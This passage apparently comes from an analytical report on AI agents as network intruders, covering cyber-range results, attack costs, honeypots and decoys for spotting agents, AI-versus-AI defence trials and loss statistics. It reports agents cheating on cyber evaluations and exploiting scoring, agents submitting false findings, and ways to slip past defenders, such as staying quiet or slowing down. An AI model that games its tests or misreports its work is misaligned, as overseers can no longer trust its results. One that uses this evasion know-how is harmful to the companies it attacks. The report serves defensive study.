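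Newer data fit the constant-rate model poorly. For Opus 4.6, which has a 50% horizon of 14.5 hours, it predicts an 80% horizon of about 4 hours 40 minutes. METR estimated 63 minutes, a fourteenth of the 50% horizon. Even if the 14.5 hours were lowered by the full 20% of the March correction, the 50% horizon would still be 11 times the 80% horizon.

Hamilton (2026) estimated a falling failure rate, which explains some of this. With a falling rate, the exponent contains (t/H)^k instead of t/H. Ord reports that k is around 0.6 for most AI agents and has changed little as models improved. The 80% horizon is then about a seventh of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is less than a thousandth of it. The model with the ten-hour horizon would be 99% reliable only on tasks that take an expert about half a minute.

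k also differs between agents and people, for whom it is about 0.37. If an agent and a human expert had the same 50% horizon, the agent would succeed more often on a task an eighth as long (82% against 73%) but less often on a task eight times as long (9% against 22%). Human performance falls more slowly as tasks get longer, as one would expect if people are better at staying on course, although Zhao's result about mixtures of easy and hard tasks applies here too.

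The half-minute figure is too uncertain to rely on. Ord points out that the curves used by Hamilton and METR fit the data about equally well but give 99% horizons that differ by a factor of 20. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could spoil the result. Hamilton objects that the logistic curve forces the failure rate on short tasks towards zero, when even the best systems make some random errors.

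### Best and dependable performance

Instead of extrapolating, researchers can give models easy tasks and count the errors. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), a benchmark by Kelly and colleagues at Google, has 544 questions that people find easy, built from questions that at least one model had answered wrongly. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86% when a model had to answer a question and its close variants correctly on every try.

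Many benchmarks count a task as solved if the model succeeds at least once in several tries, whereas Kelly and colleagues require it to succeed every time. A model with a 90% chance of success on each of five independent tries has a 99.999% chance of succeeding at least once, but only a 59% chance of succeeding all five times. The stricter measure is the relevant one for steps that an intruder cannot retry.

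Very little of the benchmark resembles hacking. Errors in reading images accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and an agent that works through text commands would avoid most of them. The 86% figure is therefore probably too pessimistic for an intruder, but it strongly suggests that the best models still make elementary mistakes.

On longer tasks, the gap between an agent's best and dependable performance arises partly because the agent consistently solves some tasks and consistently fails others. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose 50% horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks of roughly that length, GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If company networks vary in the same way, a 50% success rate understates the danger to some companies and overstates it for others.

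Results on harder security work also depend on which measure the testers report. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that OpenAI's model solved 20 of 22 narrow challenges at least once. On a set of attack scenarios that require many steps in sequence, it succeeded 59% of the time on average, up from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July 2026. Irregular also asked the models to find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, and neither model solved any in the top category, Elite. GPT-6 Astra did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, which suggests that human ideas of difficulty are only a rough guide to where an agent will fail.

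### Attacks on simulated networks

Cyber ranges test coherence more directly than collections of separate tasks, because an agent must use what it learned in one stage to get through the next. The Last Ones, the 32-step range from the last section, has about 20 machines in four sub-networks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. The agent starts with access to the network and must copy sensitive data from a protected database. McFadyen and colleagues describe a route with nine milestones that involves stealing passwords, moving between machines and figuring out how unfamiliar programs work. Software condenses the agent's record of its work along the way, so the agent can continue for up to 100 million tokens.

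In April 2026, Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones, which no publicly released model had done before. A later version finished it in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The later Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, the institute's other range at the time, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

If all 32 steps were equally hard, a 60% success rate would mean that the agent eventually got through each step 98.4% of the time, and a 30% rate would mean 96.3%. These figures allow for any number of retries, so they are higher than step reliability as the model defines it. With only ten attempts each, the true success rate behind 6 out of 10 could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 88%, and the rate behind 3 out of 10 anywhere from 7% to 65%, so the difference between the two models could easily be luck.

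The Last Ones was weakly defended, and its designers had planted a route for the agent to find. AISI's next major range, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no planted route. It simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building and securing it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on December 1 that both OpenAI models, running without human help and with their cyber safeguards switched off, broke in on every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

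Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. Its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of the runs it finished, with medians of 42.6 hours and $429. An unrelated infrastructure fault cut short its twelfth run.

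A setup error made the test easier than AISI intended by letting the agents reach more internal systems at the start, although they had no passwords. Thesis9 reports that AISI considers this equivalent to an attacker who already has a foothold. The results are therefore better evidence of how well the models move through a network than of whether they could have got in from outside.

An agent that succeeds in all 12 runs may still be fairly unreliable. One with a true success rate of 78% would succeed 12 times in a row about one time in 20. AISI would need 299 successes without a failure to establish a 99% success rate with the usual 95% confidence. At $168 each, those runs would cost about $50,000, which is affordable, but they would take more than six months if the institute ran them one after another.

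Running times matter because defenders may contain the agent before it finishes. Suppose the agent raises an alert as soon as it starts, and containment takes ten hours on average, as in the last section's illustration. An agent that needs 42.6 hours would finish before containment 1% of the time. The figure rises to 21% for an agent that needs 15.4 hours and 59% for one as fast as the quickest run. OpenAI's newer model would thus be much more likely than its predecessor to finish before containment, although both had perfect scores.

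### The cost of a run

A long attempt costs from about a dollar to several hundred dollars, depending mainly on the model. The first four rows of the table give the estimated price of a 100-million-token run at the developers' advertised rates, and the last two give the median cost of a successful run.

| Model | Released | Range | Cost per run | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | The Last Ones | $85 | Did not finish |
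| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | The Last Ones | $85 | Did not finish |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | April 2026 | The Last Ones | $1.19 | Did not get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | The Last Ones | $46 | Got about as far as Opus 4.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Zero Energy | $429 | 11 of 11 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | Zero Energy | $168 | 12 of 12 |

The cost of a complete intrusion fell a great deal over the year, although the cost per run did not fall steadily because the best models took on harder work. In early 2026, $85 bought an unfinished attack on a weakly defended network, and by November $168 bought a finished attack on a hardened one. The median cost on the same range fell by 61% between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released about two months apart.

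At these prices an agent can fail very often and still be worth using. The human team in the last section's example spent $25,000 for each successful intrusion. An agent that costs $168 per attempt would match that figure if it succeeded against one company in 149. This leaves out the operator's time, the cost of internet infrastructure and the difficulty of getting a capable model without its safeguards, so the real break-even rate would be higher, but still far below the success rates in the ranges.

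The price differences between models are even larger on simple work. AISI compared costs on tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, about 45 times less. An attacker who needs only simple, repeatable steps has little reason to pay for the most capable model.

### How the failed runs fail

Success counts don't distinguish agents that lacked a skill from agents that lost track of the task. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*, which describes the multi-step scenarios that GPT-6 Astra later attempted, reports that models often do well on individual tasks such as writing code or analysing a network. They fail when they have to put those tasks in order, follow a branching plan or repair problems they caused themselves. Deng and colleagues similarly traced more than half of their failed runs to poor planning or lost information.

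The evidence from The Last Ones is less clear. GLM-5.2 used slightly fewer tokens than any other model to reach step 7, then kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11, where it stalled. AISI says the progress curves cannot show whether such a model lacks the hacking skill for a particular step or the ability to sustain a long plan. The difference is important for defenders because an agent that lacks one skill will stop at the same obstacle in every similar network, while one that loses its way at random will sometimes get through if its operator runs enough copies.

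Some of GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on Zero Energy may reflect the limits of the test. Thesis9 reports that AISI thinks the model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions. The successful models behaved in ways AISI had not seen before in its ranges, forming hypotheses about the network, running experiments, and building or repairing their own tools. An agent that can do this may be able to recover from a mistake that would have ended an earlier model's run.

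A failed run can also help the next attacker. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes a model that saved time and money by using another model's progress on the same target. Several incomplete attempts can therefore add up to a complete intrusion if the earlier ones leave behind something that the defender does not remove.

Some recorded successes are also suspect. In July 2026, AISI reported that it found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. METR has people review runs in which the agent appears to have exploited the scoring, and rescores them where necessary. Without such checks, testers would overestimate how often agents do the work they were given.

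### Tests without defenders

None of the published ranges had a security team trying to stop the agent. The Last Ones and Cooling Tower also had no defensive tools and no penalty for setting off alerts. Zero Energy had automated security controls, but nobody watched for the agent. The results therefore cannot show whether either Astra model would escape notice, keep its access or cause real damage in a company that was actively defending itself.

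Without a penalty for failures, a perfect score is hard to interpret, because the retry formula gives every agent a 100% chance of finishing, however low its step reliability, as long as it has enough time and money. On a 32-step attack, an agent that succeeds at 95% of its tries makes about two mistakes, while the agent in the last section, which succeeds at half its tries, makes about 32. Both would score 12 out of 12 in a range without defenders. With the same 10% chance of an alert per mistake, the 95% agent would finish unnoticed 84% of the time, and the 50% agent 5% of the time. To tell them apart, testers would have to report the failed actions within successful runs.

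Other omissions could bias the results in either direction. Zero Energy is smaller than most company networks and has no cloud systems or real users, so an agent has less to search through but also fewer weaknesses to find and nobody to deceive. The agents also had no internet access. AISI, quoted in Thesis9, calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling" because it expects that the models can do more than it measured. That is reasonable for hacking skill, but it is a less reliable guide to success against a live defence, where the same skill might produce a lower score.

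A related weakness of time-horizon tasks is that they are well specified and software can score them. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic check. The messy parts of an intrusion include deciding which of a company's systems matter and whether a strange response means someone has noticed the attack.

RAND argues that evaluations should now include active defenders, since tests on passive targets may soon be too easy to be informative. AISI said in May that it was adding active defences to its ranges. According to Thesis9, the next version of Zero Energy will separately test agents that start outside the network and agents that start from an existing foothold.

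### Which agents are still unreliable

The best models are no longer unreliable on undefended networks of moderate size. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra completed a range that AISI had expected to last much longer, in every run that they were able to finish. GPT-6 Astra is still unreliable on harder problems, where it failed 41% of the time in Irregular's scenarios and solved none of the Elite challenges. Both models may also be unreliable on defended networks, where no published range has tested them.

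Most criminals cannot easily use the Astra models in the form that AISI tested. Thesis9 reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards on higher-risk security work and reserved a more permissive version for approved users, whom it monitors. Open-weight models have no such supervision, and their safeguards did little to impede AISI's tests. However, they trail the best closed models by several months, and the two open-weight models in the table could not finish even The Last Ones.

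The median GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy costs about as much as 141 runs of DeepSeek V4-Pro on The Last Ones. Those 141 runs would be of little use to an attacker if they all stalled at the same step, but they would be good value if the attacker spread them over 141 companies and needed only the short, simple steps that DeepSeek V4-Pro already performs reliably.

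## Tests of how easily AI attackers are noticed

An agent's mistakes help the defender only if somebody notices them. The ranges in the last section could not measure whether anyone would, because no security team was watching. Researchers have come closer by testing agents on a live network, leaving traps on the open internet, planting fake passwords and, in a few cases, setting an attacking agent against a defending one.

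### From events to alerts

A company's computers record events such as logins, file transfers and programs starting. *BlueSTAR* (2026), a design for automated cyber defence, describes the usual arrangement, in which a monitoring platform collects these records from across the network and raises an alert when they match a detection rule. Human analysts then judge which alerts are real and choose a response.

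Nearly all events are harmless, so even an accurate rule produces mostly false alerts. Suppose a company records 10 million harmless events a day and its rules wrongly flag one in 100,000, producing 100 false alerts. An agent takes 1,000 actions in the network that day, and 1% of them trigger a rule, adding ten real alerts. If the analysts have time to read 20 alerts picked at random, they have an 88% chance of reading at least one of the agent's ten. For a quieter intruder who triggers only one alert, the chance is 20%.

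The agent's noise clearly helps the defender in this example. But if the rules were ten times less accurate and raised 1,000 false alerts, the chance of reading at least one of the agent's ten alerts would drop to 18%. A loud attacker leaves plenty of evidence for a later investigation, but defenders are less likely to notice it in time if the rules also flag many other events. The model's alert probability d should therefore count only alerts that somebody reads and believes, which makes it lower than the rate at which rules fire.

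Software can group alerts from the same machine, so analysts don't read alerts at random and can more easily spot an agent that triggers several at once. Elastic, a company that sells such software, warns that agent attacks sharply increase the number of alerts and recommends using language models to sort them.

### Agents on a live university network

In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) had ten professionals and several AI agents look for weaknesses in a university's computer science networks, which had about 8,000 machines. They paid each professional $2,000 and asked for at least ten hours of work. Their own system, ARTEMIS, has a supervising agent that assigns tasks to other agents. They ran two configurations of it for 16 hours each and scored the first ten hours.

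The better ARTEMIS configuration reported 11 weaknesses, nine of them real, and came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. The other also reported 11, but only six were real. Seven of ARTEMIS's 22 reports were false, compared with two of the professionals' 71. In one case, ARTEMIS reported that a default password had worked because it saw the server's standard code for success, when the server had actually sent it back to the login page.

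The cheaper configuration cost $18 an hour, compared with about $60 for a professional tester, but it made five false reports. The more accurate configuration cost $59 an hour, so the study doesn't show that an agent can match a good professional at a third of the price.

It also provides very little evidence about how noisy AI agents are. The university's IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions that they would normally have blocked. The defences evidently flagged some activity, but Lin and colleagues do not report how many alerts came from agents and how many from people. All the professionals began by scanning the network, so scanning is not unique to agents. ARTEMIS probably generated more traffic per hour than a person, because it ran up to eight agents at once and followed up noteworthy scan results immediately. One professional, by contrast, noted a vulnerable server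 and never went back to it.

### Looking for agents among ordinary attacks

A honeypot is a decoy system with no legitimate users, so anyone who connects to it is suspect. For *LLM Agent Honeypot*, a Palisade Research project, Reworr and Volkov (2024) put honeypots on ten internet addresses and recorded 8,130,731 attempted attacks in about three months. That is roughly 9,000 per address per day, though the researchers had taken steps to attract attackers. They found eight possible AI agents, or about one per million attempts.

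The researchers used two signs to identify agents. The honeypots' responses contained instructions for a language model, which a simple script would ignore but an agent might follow. A person might follow them too, so the researchers also measured response times. Their own test agents typically replied within 1.7 seconds, whereas a person needs several seconds to read and type. In one session, the attacker followed the planted instructions but often took more than ten seconds between commands, which suggests that it was a person.

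The true number of agents could be lower than eight, because a false-positive rate of one in a million would be enough to produce all eight detections. It could also be higher, because any agent that ignored the planted text was not counted. The honeypots imitated only one type of remote login service, and the results date from January 2025, so they are weak evidence of how common agents are now.

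Planted instructions have also become less useful because developers train newer models to resist them. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) instead uses honeypots that require something from the intruder, such as a written record of a change before the service releases a password. Models word these records differently, and the wording, combined with the names that agents gave for themselves, identified the right model out of 15 about 90% of the time. Other tests identified the software controlling the agent, out of four candidates, 92% of the time. The wording still helped to identify models when the researchers told agents to give a false name.

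Every attacker in these tests was an agent, so the results show that agents leave distinctive traces but not that a defender could pick out an agent among millions of scripts. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, described knowledge of agents' signatures and behaviour as "almost entirely lacking". They recommended that organisations already running honeypots start collecting data on agents.

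### Decoys inside the target

Defenders can also plant fake passwords, files and servers in or beside real systems. *Rouxii* (2026) cites an early set of decoys and traps that protected eleven practice machines with a reported success rate of 100%. Three other sets of experiments allow a comparison of attacks with and without decoys.

*Perry* (2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on a simulated network with three arrangements of decoys. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (Roh, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) used an AI model to read a web application's source code and plan decoys for it. Once a visitor touches a decoy or attacks a part of the site that the model judged risky, the system sends the visitor's later requests to an isolated copy. The researchers tested Claude Opus 4.8 and ARTEX, an attack program that criminals and spies have used, running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. *Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi,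 2026) tested a small open-weight model on a service that leaked a real access key, then again with a fake key in its place.

| Attacker | Experiment | Successes without decoys | Successes with decoys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | *Perry* | 2 of 10 | 0 of 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Roh and colleagues, original tasks | 26 of 40 | 5 of 40 |
| ARTEX | Roh and colleagues, original tasks | 20 of 40 | 0 of 40 (31 valid runs) |
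| ARTEX | Roh and colleagues, new tasks | 15 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Small open-weight model | Ghifiardi | 20 of 20 with the leak, 0 of 20 with the leak closed | 0 of 20 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded so rarely without decoys that its failures with them prove little. Even without decoys, an agent with a 20% success rate would fail ten times in a row 11% of the time. Claude directed about 90% of its commands at decoys, which is a more convincing result.

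Roh and colleagues have stronger evidence, and they also checked what happened on the copy. ARTEX broke into the copy on 14 of the 40 original tasks and 12 of the 20 new ones while the real site stayed intact, so the defence often diverted a working attack instead of preventing it. On the original tasks, the system identified ARTEX after a median of six requests and 27 seconds. The conditions favoured the defence because the defender had the source code and the system never had to work out which requests came from the same visitor. The system never mistook a harmless automated visitor for an attacker in 117 runs, but that visitor only followed links. The study also didn't test whether blocking a suspicious visitor would have worked equally well.

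In Ghifiardi's tests, closing the leak stopped every theft without any decoys. The fake key prevented no further thefts, but it exposed the agent in 19 of 20 sessions and let the system cut off its access. The placement of decoys also mattered. In an earlier pair of runs with a different small model, the decoys sat beside the real leak, and the agent ignored them and took the records in six requests.

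In another of Ghifiardi's tests, a legitimate AI agent found the fake key, used it instead of the real one it already had, and lost its access. Defenders trust decoys because honest users have no reason to touch them. If companies let more AI agents work in their systems, that reasoning will weaken and decoys will start to produce false alarms as well.

### Whether credulous agents are easier to trap

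In *The First Agentic Cyberattack Is Here*, Karpf argues that defenders should exploit the AI agent's tendency to invent findings, as seen in the GTG-1002 campaign. An agent so prone to reporting finds that it makes some up should also readily accept fake passwords and worthless databases. Its operator then has to spend time checking them, and the agent reveals itself to defenders when it touches one.

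ARTEX's reports support the part about wasted time. In 30 of 110 valid runs with decoys, it reported a planted secret as genuine, and in 20 of those it had no working attack. In five, it called one item a decoy but still reported another fake as real. Opus 4.8 never submitted a planted secret in 80 runs. The researchers had asked both to be sceptical of conveniently placed shortcuts, but they recorded the two attackers' answers differently, so better judgement may not explain the whole gap.

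Opus 4.8 submitted none of the fake secrets, yet the decoys and the diversion to the copy still cut its successes from 26 to 5. An agent can expose itself without being fooled, because the obvious way to check a password is to try it. ARTEX correctly concluded that one administrator password was fake after the login failed, but that attempt would have alerted a defender who had planted the password. Better checking therefore prevents false reports to the operator, but it prevents detection only if the agent recognises the decoy before using it.

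Some agents can recognise decoys. *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots* (2026) points out that a fixed script may keep attacking a decoy, whereas an agent can reconsider whether a suspicious machine is worth attacking. Pasquini and colleagues cite a test in which an agent identified honeypots 97% of the time when its instructions described what to look for, and 19% of the time when they did not. The test used widely available open-source honeypots, and decoys built for one company would probably be harder to recognise. An agent wary of decoys may also skip genuine targets, which would help the defender.

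Mittelsteadt and colleagues think false findings are rapidly becoming less of a problem. They note that the software project curl, which was flooded with invented bug reports in 2025, was getting more reports of confirmed flaws in 2026 than before AI. This is indirect evidence about intruders, because someone looking for bugs can take their time checking each one on their own computer, which an intruder usually cannot do.

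### Trials against active defenders

Few published trials let the defender respond, and none of those described here compares how many alerts AI agents and human attackers trigger on the same network.

*Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed test. In 20 trials, Claude Opus 4.6 imitated five known state-linked hacking groups. Another AI agent, running either the same model or a much smaller one, had 30 minutes to prepare and then defended the network. Half the trials took place on a simulated company network and half on a military one.

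The defender noticed the attacker in 13 trials, after 8 minutes to two hours (median about 30 minutes). Scanning and repeated failed logins were the main triggers. Three trials have no usable detection time. In the other four, the defender never noticed the attacker (the paper's text says three, but its list of trials shows four). In one of these, the attacker made more than 80,000 login attempts against the smaller defending model, so even a very noisy attack can evidently go unnoticed if the defender isn't looking in the right place.

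Early detection didn't predict the result. The attacker that the defender noticed fastest, after 8 minutes, later compromised 12 machines, including the defender's own. On the military network, the attackers compromised nothing in nine of ten trials, whether or not the defender noticed them, because barriers inside the network confined them to its edge. Balassone and colleagues concluded that the network's layout and changing default passwords in advance mattered more than real-time detection. All the attackers ran the same model. A human security team might have noticed more or responded better.

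*StealthBench* (Dawson and Wood, 2026) measured how careful AI attackers were instead of whether they were detected. Dawson and Wood gave eight models 14 hacking tasks that each had a discreet solution and a careless one, without telling the models to be discreet. Across 771 runs, the models completed the task discreetly in 44% and carelessly in another 25%. Opus 4.8 had the highest rate of discreet success, at 54% of its runs. More skilled models were not reliably more discreet. GLM 5.2 completed the most tasks but was careless in 36% of its runs.

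These figures show how agents behave by default, and agents may be less noisy when their operator wants them to stay hidden. A panel of three AI models, all among the eight tested, made the judgements behind the figures. The panel counted errors such as altering real users' accounts, which could upset a client without triggering any alert. There was no human comparison group, so the results cannot show that agents are more careless than people.

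### Speed and repetition as signs

Defenders can see the requests an agent sends and, once it is inside, the commands it runs, but not its reasoning or instructions. They have to infer from the pattern of this activity whether an agent is responsible.

Fast replies help to distinguish an AI agent from a person, but not from the scripts that make up most attacks on an exposed server. Reworr and Volkov found that most ordinary automated attacks also responded in under 1.7 seconds. Speed should be a more useful sign inside a company network, where people do much of the work, although backup programs and the company's own AI agents are fast too. Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect hostile agents to blend in with legitimate ones.

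Repetition and incoherence may be more distinctive. AI-assisted sorting of security records first revealed the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Elastic lists signs that responders saw in that intrusion: the agent repeated actions that had already succeeded, followed skilled moves with malformed or pointless commands, and left encryption keys behind. Some of these signs resemble the failures of coherence in laboratory tests. Elastic recommends using them to help interpret other alerts, not as grounds for blocking someone. It gives more weight to actions that any intruder has to take, such as collecting passwords or contacting unusual outside addresses.

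*One breach, please, and make no mistakes* (Kramarz, 2026), written for Cisco's security research group Talos, describes most public agent attacks so far as loud and reliant on volume. Kramarz attributes this to the current generation of agents and expects attacks to become quieter as attackers start to prioritise staying hidden.

Slowing down gives defenders more time to contain an attack if they notice it. In the earlier example, where containment took ten hours on average, an attacker who needed one more hour after an alert had a 90% chance of finishing before containment. If an agent took ten hours instead and still raised an alert at the start, its chance would fall to 37%. To get back to 90%, slowing down would have to cut the chance of an alert from 100% to 15%.

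It is less clear how much slowing down reduces the number of intrusions. An agent that spends ten times as long on each network completes a tenth as many intrusions in a week, but its operator can run ten agents at once, and waiting uses little computing. The campaign still takes longer to reach each victim's data, which gives warnings more time to spread to the remaining targets. Slowing down also does not by itself reduce the number of mistakes, since an agent that tries a fake password gives itself away whether it waits a second or a day first.

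## The harm done by unskilled intruders, skilled intruders and worms

Trials with decoys and AI defenders test whether anyone would notice an agent, but they don't measure how much damage it might do first. Past attacks by amateurs, professionals and worms are the best available guide to that damage, since an AI agent has something in common with each. Amateurs have relied on simple methods, professionals have followed one plan for months, and worms have infected hundreds of thousands of machines without any judgement.

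### What cyberattacks cost

Victims of online crime reported $20.9 billion in losses to the FBI in 2025, 26% more than in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026). Fraud, such as fake investment schemes, accounted for 85% of the losses, and little came from break-ins to company networks. Ransomware victims filed only about 3,600 of more than a million complaints and reported $32.3 million in losses, or about $9,000 per complaint. The FBI considers the ransomware loss figure too low because many victims leave out downtime and repairs, according to Security Point Break (2026).

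Gangs usually collect ransoms in cryptocurrency, whose transactions are public, so researchers can count payments without asking the victims. The Defiant's *Ransomware Payments Topped $800 Million in 2025* reports that Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, found about $820 million in ransom payments in 2025. This was 8% less than in 2024, even though gangs claimed about 50% more attacks. Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Payments Decline 8% as Attacks Surge 50%* adds that the total could exceed $900 million as Chainalysis identifies more payments, which would erase the decline. Even then, income per claimed attack would have fallen by about a third.

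One reason is that fewer victims pay. Infosecurity Magazine reports that 29% of victims paid in 2025, down from 63% a year earlier. The *2026 DBIR* (2026), a yearly study of data breaches by the American telecoms company Verizon, gives a similar share for 2025, 31%, but only 35% for 2024. Both sources show that most victims now refuse to pay, but they differ on how sudden the change was.

Ransom payments made up 32% of ransomware losses in the US insurance claims behind Verizon's *2026 Breach Impact Study* (2026). If the same proportion held worldwide, $820 million in ransoms would imply about $2.6 billion in total losses. The true total is almost certainly higher, because two British attacks in 2025, on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover and the retailer Marks & Spencer, together cost more than $2.6 billion.

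### Why averages mislead

Most attacks cost far less than the average, because a few enormous losses raise the average. The table compares the public records in Cyentia Institute's *IRIS 2025* (2025) with Verizon's insurance claims and IBM's survey, as summarised in Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report*.

| Data | Median loss | Largest losses | Average loss |
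|---|---|---|---|
| Cyentia, public records, 2015–2024 | $603,000 | Top 5% above $32 million | $14 million |
| Verizon, US insurance claims, 2019–2025 | $83,000 | Top 2.5% above $5 million | Unpublished, but at least $1 million |
| IBM, survey of breached organisations, 2026 | Not given | Not given | $4.99 million |

Losses like these roughly follow a lognormal curve, which means that their logarithms follow a bell curve. The median and the 95th percentile determine its spread, σ. For Cyentia's data, in millions of dollars:

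σ = ln(32 / 0.603) / 1.645 ≈ 2.41

The average is then the median multiplied by e^(σ²/2), or about $11 million. On this curve, the cheaper half of all incidents causes less than 1% of the losses, and the most expensive 1% causes more than half. The actual average of $14 million is higher still, so the real tail is heavier than the curve's. Verizon's data have the same feature. A lognormal curve through its median and its top 2.5% gives an average of about $740,000, whereas Verizon says the real one has seven figures. (It keeps the exact number to itself, partly so that language models won't spread it.)

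This makes small samples unreliable. A study of 100 incidents has a 37% chance of including none from the most expensive 1%, in which case it would badly underestimate the average cost.

Cyentia's median is seven times Verizon's mainly because the two cover different victims. Losses tend to become public through lawsuits and company filings, which favours large losses. Many of Verizon's claims come from small businesses, and its median would be even lower if it included the 45% of claims with no recorded loss. But both datasets leave out much of the indirect cost, such as damage to a company's reputation.

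Estimates of national and global losses differ even more. The Consumer Federation of America put US losses from online crime in 2025 at $148.2 billion, about seven times the FBI's figure, because it included an estimate of unreported losses (summarised in beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes*, 2026). The research company Cybersecurity Ventures produced a widely quoted global figure of $10.5 trillion a year, a projection that assumed 15% annual growth and included lost productivity and stolen intellectual property.

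Heavy tails make such extrapolations unreliable. Florêncio and Herley point out in *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (2011) that if one person in a survey of 1,000 claims to have lost $50,000, scaling the survey up to 200 million adults adds $10 billion to the national total. That person may be exaggerating, and no one could tell from the other 999 answers.

### Comparing attackers by skill

No database records how skilled an intruder was. Investigators infer skill from the attacker's tools, targets and apparent motive, and each organisation does this differently. Verizon sorts breaches into patterns, two of which roughly separate unskilled from skilled intruders. Basic web application attacks are simple break-ins to websites and online accounts, often with a stolen password. System intrusions are more complicated and usually combine several hacking techniques with malicious software.

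| | Basic web application attacks | System intrusions |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded incidents | 3,217 | 14,309 |
| Incidents with a confirmed data breach | 2,281 (71%) | 13,758 (96%) |
| Breaches for money | 74% | 88% |
| Breaches for espionage | 23% | 12% |
| Most common type of data | Passwords and other credentials (52%) | Internal emails, plans and reports (93%) |

These figures don't show that complicated attacks succeed more often. An attack usually enters the database only after someone notices damage, so most failures are missing. The pattern also partly reflects how far the intruder got. An amateur who steals one password and leaves has carried out a basic attack, but one who goes on to install ransomware would probably count as a system intruder. A simple method also isn't a reliable sign of an unskilled attacker, since espionage is almost twice as common among the basic attacks.

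Simulated attacks give a better idea of how often low-effort attempts work. Verizon found that when companies send their own staff fake phishing emails, a median of 1.4% of recipients click. If each of 50 employees independently has a 1.4% chance of clicking, the chance that at least one does is 51%. An attacker must do much more after a click to cause a breach, but one with modest skill and a long list of addresses will get many clicks.

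Criminals also buy and sell access to company networks, so an unfinished intrusion has a market price. Sellers typically asked about $700 for an ordinary account and $1,300 for an administrator's. At DeepSeek V4-Pro's estimated $1.19 per run on a cyber range, an agent would cover its computing costs if one run in 588 produced an ordinary account to sell. But a glut of stolen accounts would probably push the price down.

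The type of harm depends more on motive than on skill. Kutscher describes criminals in 2025 as seeking immediate impact and spies as seeking to stay in a network for as long as possible. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026) reports that 16% of the groups it observed in 2025 were espionage groups, twice the share in 2024, and 41% were seeking money. Extortionists have to reveal themselves eventually, and in 44% of Mandiant's ransomware cases the victim first learned of the intrusion from the attacker.

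North Korea is an exception to the usual division between states that spy and criminals who steal. Its hackers took about $2 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, 59% of all that was stolen that year (Garcia, 2025, *North Korea stole a record amount of crypto—again*). Most of it came from a single theft of about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit. The thieves compromised a developer at the company that supplied Bybit's wallet software, then altered the software so that Bybit's staff unknowingly approved the transfer. It was a long, targeted operation, and a mistake at almost any step could have exposed it.

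So far, most criminals who use AI appear to have low or moderate skill. Anthropic gave Verizon data on 793 attackers it caught misusing its models between March 2025 and February 2026. It rated fewer than 1% of them as a high or critical risk, based on signs such as technical sophistication. But the data cover only the attackers Anthropic noticed, so the most careful ones may be missing.

Quiet spies are missing from the incident records for the same reason, and even discovered intrusions may be poorly understood. Companies commonly keep activity logs for 90 days, but intruders using a back door called BRICKSTORM stayed for 393 days on average, so many victims could not work out how the attackers got in or what they took. Ransomware records are also flawed, because victims who pay quickly may never appear on a gang's public list, and Verizon suspects that gangs invent some of the victims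 they list.

### Simple methods and large losses

Lapsus$, a loose group whose best-known members were British teenagers, broke into Nvidia, Microsoft, Okta, Uber and Rockstar Games in 2022. Its members tricked help desks, bribed employees, took over people's phone numbers and sent staff repeated login requests until somebody approved one. The US government's Cyber Safety Review Board concluded in 2023 that these cheap, well-known methods worked even against companies with strong defences.

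The group hardly tried to hide. It asked its followers on the messaging service Telegram to vote on whose data to leak next, and Microsoft reported that members had joined victims' crisis calls. Rockstar said recovering from the break-in cost it $5 million, about a third of the average loss Cyentia reported.

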